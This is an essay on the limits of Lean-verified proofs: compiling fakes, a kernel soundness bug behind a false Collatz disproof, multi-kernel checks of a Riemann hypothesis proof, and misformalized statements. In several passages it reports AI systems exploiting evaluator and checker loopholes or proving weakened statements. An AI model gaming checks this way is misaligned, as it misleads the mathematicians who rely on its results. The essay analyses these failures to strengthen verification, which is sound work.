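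*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, presents seven tiny files that all compile without errors. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one seems to prove that 1 is prime. The axiom list exposes two of the six fakes. A third skips Lean's kernel, so it fails only when someone runs the kernel over the compiled file, which Lean users call a replay. The other three pass every kernel because they change a type or definition so that a familiar-looking statement means something else, and a person has to read the definitions to notice.

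### Buzzard's four questions

"Checked in Lean" can therefore mean several things. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, set out four questions on his blog, Xena, for anyone judging a Lean proof, especially one by an AI system:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

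The first question is about meaning, and no kernel can settle it. Computer tests can settle the other three if someone sets them up carefully.

How much care is needed in checking a proof depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It counts every unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even when there is no intent to deceive. AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its evaluators only because the loopholes scored well, and training a system to get proofs past Lean rewards loopholes in the same way.

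### What compiling can demand

To compile a proof, Lean goes through all the source files, builds each term and passes it to the kernel. Anyone with a decent computer can do this for an ordinary project. This was harder for Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

A team of Claude agents wrote the formal proof in 11 days in August 2026. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents proved 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. They usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones this way.

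Buzzard, who had a five-year grant of £1 million for his own formal proof, at first thought Anthropic's email came from a crank. He later put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, because compiling a Lean file can run programs contained in it, and these could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the 13.4 million lines then compiled, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib does.

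The main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. For the smaller ones, Claude could build on an earlier formal proof by other people, which covers every odd prime below 37. A written proof can handle this split in a sentence, but in Lean the final theorem does not compile unless the two parts fit together exactly.

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the written proof was right, so the result added little to his confidence in the theorem. Relying on a machine supplied by Anthropic would have been less comfortable if the theorem had been in doubt.

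### Comparing the proof with the statement

A program called Comparator saves people from searching 13 million lines for a changed definition. Someone writes a short challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of its proof, and imports only a library they trust. Comparator checks that the long proof establishes the same statement. It compares the two after Lean has expanded them into full terms, so a misleading symbol or name doesn't affect the result. It also checks the axioms and runs a kernel over the proof.

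The result is reliable only under certain conditions, according to a copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms. For example, the user must not have compiled the long proof beforehand, because code inside it could have altered the challenge file. The sandbox must also work, and the kernel must be correct.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 the kernel was not correct. The proof that revealed this was about the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple procedure: halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 6, this gives

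6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False.

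In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, traced the bug to a missing check in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. People define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its terms. For the whole numbers, these are 0 and the successor function S. The type is nested if its terms can contain, say, lists of terms of the same type. For example, a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel replaces "list of family trees" with an auxiliary type that it creates.

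A type like "list" has a parameter, which specifies what the list contains. Some types have a parameter that none of their parts mentions. When the kernel built the auxiliary type for one of these, it dropped the parameter and never checked what the author had put there. The author could put in an expression that broke the typing rules, the equivalent of adding 3 to a triangle, and derive False from it.

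Lean's usual front end checks these parameters and would have caught the expression. But a Lean file can contain a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura disagreed, because an attacker can also write compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When a term takes a component out of a structure, as `h.1` does in the proof of `swap`, nanoda did not check the name of the structure's type. The false proof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted because of this bug, and placed it where Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot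 rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Two human readers with unrelated blind spots rarely accept the same wrong proof by chance. The Collatz case was different because the proof exploited flaws in both checkers. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because Mario Carneiro had modelled its treatment of inductive types on Lean's. A separate program is therefore a weaker safeguard if it copies the original's design, or if someone can search for a wrong proof that both accept.

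De Moura's team released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. They later made the kernel check that the parameters behave as parameters, and added the exploit to a public set of tests for kernels. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes. It found several in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds its inductive types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in that code cannot lead to a contradiction. Selsam's search, which de Moura described two days later, weakens the first criticism, because nanoda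 would have stopped a proof that used any of those bugs. The second still holds, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

A bug outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed a meaningless proof of the theorem with the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays beside a finished proof. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up text, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. To guard against such bugs, careful checkers export the finished proof terms to a data file that contains no code to run, then give the file to separate kernels.

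### Kernels with a proof of their own

Joachim Breitner, who had reviewed the July fix, wanted a checker that came with a proof that it never accepts a false claim. His first attempt used set theory to justify every step of a check and was too slow for practical use (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). He then supervised Claude while it wrote a kernel called con-leche and a formal proof about it.

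The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and its terms as members of those sets. It shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a consistent interpretation of this kind. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July and also addresses the concern that Lean's logic itself might contain a contradiction. The extra safety does not make checking slower. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

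However, the proof is about con-leche's source code, and a bug in the compiler that turns this code into a running program could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, relies on a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug.

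Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The precaution was nevertheless in place by the time of the next famous proof.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts in number theory and Lean had vetted this statement. Alpöge's code proves four more theorems, including the corresponding claim for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

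The first step was to compile the proof. Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition there. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

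To compare Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement, members of the community then wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, showed that the theorem was exactly the one in the file. The axiom list contained only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

That left the kernels. The code was written for Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the fault that Ilunga described, so a clean compile and a row of check marks would not have been enough. The results were as follows:

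| Kernel | Written in | Proof that the kernel is sound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | C++ | no | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Rust | no | accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | in progress | accepted all files |
| con-leche | Lean | yes | accepted, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | yes, by way of con-leche | accepted |

Lean4lean at first hit its step limit in five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no answer because the proof used a kind of type that they did not yet support. Someone had to read the logs to learn that neither problem was a rejection of the proof.

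Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks using the archive Alpöge had published. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and passed a replay through Lean's kernel, and that the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems those theorems rest on.

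Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the AI system that had found the proof also helped to test it. Others could repeat the runs without Claude, because Rubinstein published his scripts and Sutherland published his logs, the exported proof and digital fingerprints of the files. Claude's part in the testing would be a serious weakness if everyone had relied on its summary of the results.

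On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Comparator took five hours to check it on Rubinstein's cluster with six kernels: the five in the table and a hardened version of Lean's own, which stops if it detects damage to its memory. All six accepted the proof. The cluster did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The short version is useful evidence because a flaw that depended on some oddity of the original files would have had to survive the rewriting. However, it rewrites Alpöge's argument, so it is not a second line of reasoning.

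The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. The computer checks of its proof don't explain why it is true, and Rubinstein and other mathematicians are working on a version of the proof that people can follow.

### What remains to be trusted

Con-leche's soundness proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Ordinary written proofs also rest on set theory, though Lean's logic requires slightly stronger assumptions. Hales cites a 1997 translation by Benjamin Werner of a close relative of that logic into the standard axioms plus a series of inaccessible cardinals, sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have studied these for about a century without finding a contradiction. If they found one, many theorems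 besides the Riemann hypothesis would need to be re-examined.

The checking is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in the kernel could have hidden a fault in con-leche. But for a false Riemann proof to be accepted, Alpöge's code would have to happen to exploit that fault and also pass nanoda's check.

The programs that surround a kernel can fail too. Lean's kernels use other people's code to multiply large numbers, and every kernel depends on a compiler. Several of the Riemann runs read the same exported file, so a fault in the export program could have affected all of them, but this is unlikely because Lean's own kernel and lean4lean also checked the compiled files directly. A computer's memory can change a digit at random, but to go unnoticed, the change would have to cause the same wrong result in different programs on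 different machines. For the Riemann proof, these risks are much smaller than the chance that a few expert readers would miss an error in an argument of that length.

They may grow for other proofs, because the most thorough checks need a lot of computing resources. Repeating Sutherland's check takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura points to a formal proof of more than 50 million lines and to plans for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running outside kernels cannot handle projects that large. Anyone who cannot run those checks has to rely on the proof compiling cleanly, as all seven of Sonny's files did.

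## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. The theorem the author had in mind exists only in prose and in people's heads, so the kernel has nothing to compare the statement with. A language model can compare it with an English sentence, but it has to interpret the sentence first and may misread it. Buzzard's first question about a Lean proof is whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and answering it therefore takes judgement.

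### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard gives a short example on Xena. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The definition says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition, which has the right name and looks right. A correct version has to require that a, b and c are positive.

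Lean accepts the definition because a statement can be well formed without being true. Mistakes like this are usually noticed, since nobody can prove the statement and an AI system soon finds the counterexample. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the easier theorem.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a slip on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. His version says that for every even number n from 6 upwards, there are two primes whose sum minus n is 0. In ordinary arithmetic this means the primes add up to n, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean works out 6 − 20 as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every n. Six kernels accepted the proof. Karazoupis then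 checked 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 and 3 add up to only one of them, 6.

Three of Sonny's fake theorems work in a similar way. In one, "2 + 2 = 5" is about a number system with only one number, so both sides are equal. In another, an earlier line redefines the plus sign to add an extra 1. The third uses a definition of "prime" that leaves out the requirement that a prime be at least 2.

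### An open problem that had lost a condition

Erdős problem 124 shows how this can happen without any intent to mislead. The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of some chosen whole numbers, called bases, with each power of each base used at most once. Erdős expected the answer to be yes whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

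In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, proved a version of Erdős Problem 124 and wrote the proof in Lean within hours. Lean users discussed it the next day in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn started. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this version in 1997. But a 1996 paper by Erdős and three others contains a harder version, which the AI's proof did not appear to cover.

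In the easier version, each base may contribute the number 1, as its zeroth power. The available numbers for 3, 4 and 7 are then

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Brown's criterion, a known result, applies to lists that start with 1. If no number on the list exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. Here the numbers before 7 add up to 10, and those before 9 add up to 17, so 7 and 9 both meet the condition. Every other number x on the list meets it too, because the powers of each base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least x − 1.

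That is the whole proof. In the harder version, the number 1 is excluded, so the list starts with 3, 4 and 7 and the criterion fails immediately.

Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis" and that nobody had noticed until the mathematician Boris Alexeev tried Aristotle on the problem. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the question in 1997, though he called this pure speculation. If Erdős had, the Lean statement matched the printed question but not the one he meant.

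In the thread that Nguyễn started, Buzzard asked for someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". He also pointed out that the solution was very short, which is unusual for an interesting open problem. James Hanson objected that no theorem rules out short proofs of interesting results. A surprisingly short proof is a good reason to reread the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is wrong.

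In another case, according to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof for Erdős problem 480 that relied on an error in translating the problem into a formal statement.

A question can have several reasonable formal translations with different answers. Problem 741 is about the density of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. This share may not approach a single value. For numbers that begin with the digit 1, it is 1/9 at N = 999 and close to 5/9 at N = 1,999, and it keeps rising and falling between those values as N grows. Mathematicians call the top of this range the upper density and the bottom the lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved the version of problem 741 that uses exact density and proved the version with upper density, while the version with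 lower density is still open. All three formal statements are sound, so a person has to decide which one was meant.

### When a statement depends on thousands of lines

Erdős's problems are relatively easy to review because most use only a few standard notions. In other fields, the necessary notions may be missing from Mathlib. Buzzard's example in 2025 was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither quantity.

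Stating such a conjecture requires defining the missing notions first, and a mistake in any definition can change what the statement means. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, is an extreme case. When Buzzard wrote about it in November 2026, a proposed Lean statement depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which only express the conjecture and include no proof of it.

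The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, is the theorem that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The final statement takes five lines, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter for the statement's meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

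He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out many mistakes. If someone had defined a sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, the formal statement would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a definition were so loose that it covered groups it shouldn't, the statement would be easier to prove and the proof would still compile. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for definitions that cover too much.

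### What OpenAI's Lean files prove

A formal statement can also be correct but belong to a different result. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard found that the code for about 38, or roughly one in eight, does not state the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement, but it is not the conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the Lean code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same shortcoming.

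OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It had described the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. The files may all be correct, but someone who saw that a paper came with Lean code that compiled could easily conclude that Lean had checked the main result.

### A proved theorem and a verified paper

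Even when the formal statement is exactly right, the proof in Lean may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem,

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

and a wrong proof of it. The wrong proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that both factors are never negative. At x = 0 the original expression is 1 and this product is −1, so the factorisation is wrong. The first factor is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

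When asked to write the argument in Lean and make sure it compiled, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the file compiled might think it confirmed the original argument.

This happens because an AI system revises its formal proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the original proof. If the original is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

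The main case in the paper is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can blow up in finite time, releasing a paper and a formal proof in Lean (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). OpenAI wrote that the Lean files formalize the results in its paper, but Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences.

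One is Lemma 8.6, which takes a function F on a two-dimensional torus and gives a function whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. In the paper, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F give bounds on the first m derivatives of the new function, but the Lean version requires bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both write F as a sum of waves with different frequencies:

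1. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, a wave of frequency k has a size of at most about 1/k^(m+4).
2. Taking m derivatives can multiply this by k^m, and undoing the derivative in the fixed direction can multiply it by another k. This leaves 1/k³.
3. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k is roughly proportional to k. Together they contribute about k × 1/k³ = 1/k², and these contributions add up to a finite total.

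The Lean proof assumes more than it needs. It starts with one more derivative and ends with 1/k⁴, which also gives a finite total.

This does not affect the main theorem, because the functions involved can be differentiated any number of times. But someone who reused the lemma for a function with exactly m + 4 derivatives would be relying on the written proof alone.

The other example is an estimate in the proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference changes, and its proof uses an easier fact in place of a theorem that the paper cites from the literature. Neither bound follows directly from the other.

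Bastounis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT these questions, and it described each mismatch in about three minutes. They wrote in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, which could have encouraged the model to report one. But they traced both differences through the code by hand, and anyone can compare the two versions of an estimate.

The formal theorem still holds, and Bastounis and colleagues themselves write that the Lean code shows it to be correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Three days after their paper appeared, Hales included a Navier–Stokes blowup result in his list of formalized theorems. The written proof still needs a referee, however, because it contains lemmas and arguments that Lean has not checked in the form presented there.

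The same process can help a referee if it reports where the formal proof departs from the written one. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions of a collection of research papers. One was a 2018 paper by Noam Zeilberger, who described the outcome on Mastodon (Zeilberger 2026). The formalization revealed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and an easy fix. The lemma was correct, and he suspects that the referees read its proof too quickly because they believed the lemma. As in the polynomial example, a wrong argument became a valid formal proof, but here the author learned of the error.

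### What the undecidability theorem implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always translate faithfully. Their argument uses an imaginary textbook whose author does simple algebra with a number that may not exist.

The author chooses an equation that contains n and several unknowns, and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is obviously true if N exists. But if the equation is x + y = n, it has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so N does not exist and r is undefined.

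A faithful translator should refuse to translate this passage, but a careless one could use Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Then N is 0, r is 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

To avoid this, a translator has to know whether N exists, and no program can determine this in every case. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation in at most nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. For such an equation, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program stops.

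Even an oracle that could answer Turing's question would not be enough. Someone could ask it about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if it exists, but otherwise the questions would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the oracle avoids this. With more complicated definitions, the problem becomes harder without limit, which is why they describe faithful autoformalisation as "harder than any computational problem".

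The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary papers because it is about a translator that always gives an answer and is right about every possible text. A translator could instead require a proof that N exists and flag the passage if it could not find one. It would sometimes refuse a definition that makes sense, but it would not accept a meaningless one of this kind. Good referees do the same when an author writes "the smallest n such that" without showing that there is one. People cannot decide every case either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer human translators to AI systems.

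It also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files, which arose because nothing in the process required the Lean proof to follow the paper. It doesn't help either with a question like problem 741, where no calculation can show which kind of density Erdős meant.

Experiments and audits can measure how often AI systems mistranslate in practice, and one early result was poor. In spring 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. In a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported success on 56% of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry material and reported that the system had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib. Meta's project did check whether the translations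 were faithful, but other AI systems did most of the checking. These are two readers' comments on parts of one project, and models have improved since. Still, these comments show that tens of thousands of theorems can pass Lean's kernel without anyone knowing how many of them mean what they should.

### Reviewing the statement before the search

The most reliable precaution is for people to write or review the formal statement before an AI system searches for a proof. The system then can't change the statement to suit the proof it has found, and the reviewer isn't under pressure to approve a result already announced. When Alexeev used Aristotle on Erdős problem 367, he wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

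Adamczewski and Bloom did this for a benchmark in which AI systems have to prove or disprove 68 conjectures from Erdős's problems. They took 50 of the formal statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. When a problem was ambiguous, he chose the reading that he thought best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one. Comparator then accepted only proofs of exactly those statements. This check rejects a proof of anything else, but it cannot detect when a reviewer has approved the wrong statement.

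Even experts make such mistakes. *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how David Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could have been trivially false. It amounted to the claim that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but Lean's functions need a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary value there that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, because its real part is 1.

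After Buzzard announced the work on Twitter, he and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem in the discussion that followed. Loeffler and Stoll then worked out the arbitrary value by a long calculation. It is

½(γ − log 4π) ≈ −0.98,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Since this isn't 0, the first version was correct by luck. They added a proof of this fact to Mathlib, and the current statement excludes s = 1 explicitly. That is the statement against which people checked Alpöge's proof in November 2026. Loeffler and Stoll had warned a year earlier that an AI system might exploit such an oversight and lead mathematicians to believe that it had settled a conjecture.

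### Testing definitions

Reviewers can check a definition by proving facts about it as well as by reading it. Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function satisfies ζ(2) = π²/6, that it equals Euler's product over the primes, and that it has no zeros whose real part is 1 or more. A badly wrong definition would be unlikely to pass all these tests. The kernel checks the proofs, so a reviewer only has to read the short statements and recognise them as familiar facts.

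Tests at awkward values are especially useful, because that is where many slips occur:

| Statement or definition | Slip | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 0 is a natural number | set a, b and c to 0 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 6 − 20 comes out as 0 | try the primes 3 and 3 for 20 |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | ζ(1) has an arbitrary value | find out whether it is 0 |
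| Sonny's "prime" | no requirement that a prime be at least 2 | ask whether 1 is prime |

A reviewer could test the formal definitions of the sporadic groups by checking the number of elements in each group. The smallest has 7,920, so a definition that gave a different number would be wrong. A definition that gave the right number could still describe a different group of the same size, so the reviewer would want several tests for each group.

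Another approach is for two people to state the same theorem separately, ideally in different terms, and for someone to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. In 2020 Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean using a different function,

η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …,

which equals ζ(s) multiplied by 1 − 2^(1−s). Loeffler and Stoll thought a proof that the two formal statements are equivalent would be interesting, but they had not attempted one. With such a proof, a mistake could survive only if both statements contained it. This is possible when both authors rely on the same misprinted source, as with problem 124.

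An AI system can also translate a Lean statement back into English so that a person can compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation may itself be unfaithful. They are right that the translation proves nothing, but it can still reveal a possible discrepancy for the person to check in the Lean code.

All of this is easier when the part that people must read is short. A challenge file, like the one for the Riemann hypothesis, leaves out the proof. The Riemann hypothesis file could be very short because its statement needs nothing beyond Mathlib. A file for the classification of finite simple groups would still contain about 5,600 lines of definitions. Adding reviewed definitions to Mathlib would shorten that file and spare people from checking the same definitions again for the next theorem.

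### How people steer AI formalization

Mathematicians seem to want to keep some control over this work. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) surveyed mathematics students and researchers in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave usable answers about how they wanted to work with AI, 19 wanted it to automate core parts of formalization, and 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and another four did not want to use AI at all. The most common complaint was that the tools were unreliable.

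The same researchers asked seven people with some knowledge of Lean to formalize six theorems each, working from written proofs. They did three without AI and three with any tools they liked. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to AI tools raised the probability of a correct answer by about 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50) but had no clear effect on the time participants took.

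Five of the seven wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. One, who had little experience with Lean or mathematics, left almost everything to AI and got only one of the six problems right. One person is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with users needing to understand a theorem to notice that its translation is wrong.

The study was small and took place before systems that can write a whole formal proof unaided became popular. Its participants still had to work on the code line by line, so they saw much of what the AI produced. Someone who receives a finished proof of several million lines hasn't worked through it this way, so they have to make a deliberate effort to read the statement.

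## Correct results that nobody yet understands

Every kernel in the November checks accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but in early December 2026 nobody could yet explain from beginning to end why the hypothesis is true. In 1979, three years after Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, philosophers were already arguing about whether a theorem counts as mathematical knowledge if nobody can fully explain why it is true.

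### The four-colour theorem

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. No country in it can have exactly three neighbours. If one did, we could merge it with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the country in a colour that none of its neighbours has. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument like this shows that it cannot appear in the smallest such map. They call a list of arrangements unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible arrangements proves that four colours are always enough, because the smallest five-colour map would have to contain an arrangement from the list, and none of them can appear in it.

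In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem with a short list of arrangements, each a single country with at most five neighbours. Every map contains at least one of these, but his argument for countries with exactly five neighbours was wrong, and Percy Heawood pointed out the error 11 years later. Appel and Haken's list had more than 1,800 arrangements, some of them surrounded by a ring of 14 countries. Such a ring can be coloured in 199,291 ways, not counting swaps of colours, and a program may have to consider them all. The computer ran for more than 1,000 hours.

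The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of proof. He thought that a proof convinces mathematicians, can in principle be written out formally, and is something a person can survey from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-color proof. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on evidence that the machine and its program worked, much as a physicist's belief rests partly on evidence that an instrument works. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant letting something like experiment into mathematics.

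Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a Martian mathematician so gifted that his colleagues start taking his word for results whose proofs they cannot follow. Soon they write "Simon says" in their papers as a justification. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, and that only good evidence of the computer's reliability could make it more respectable.

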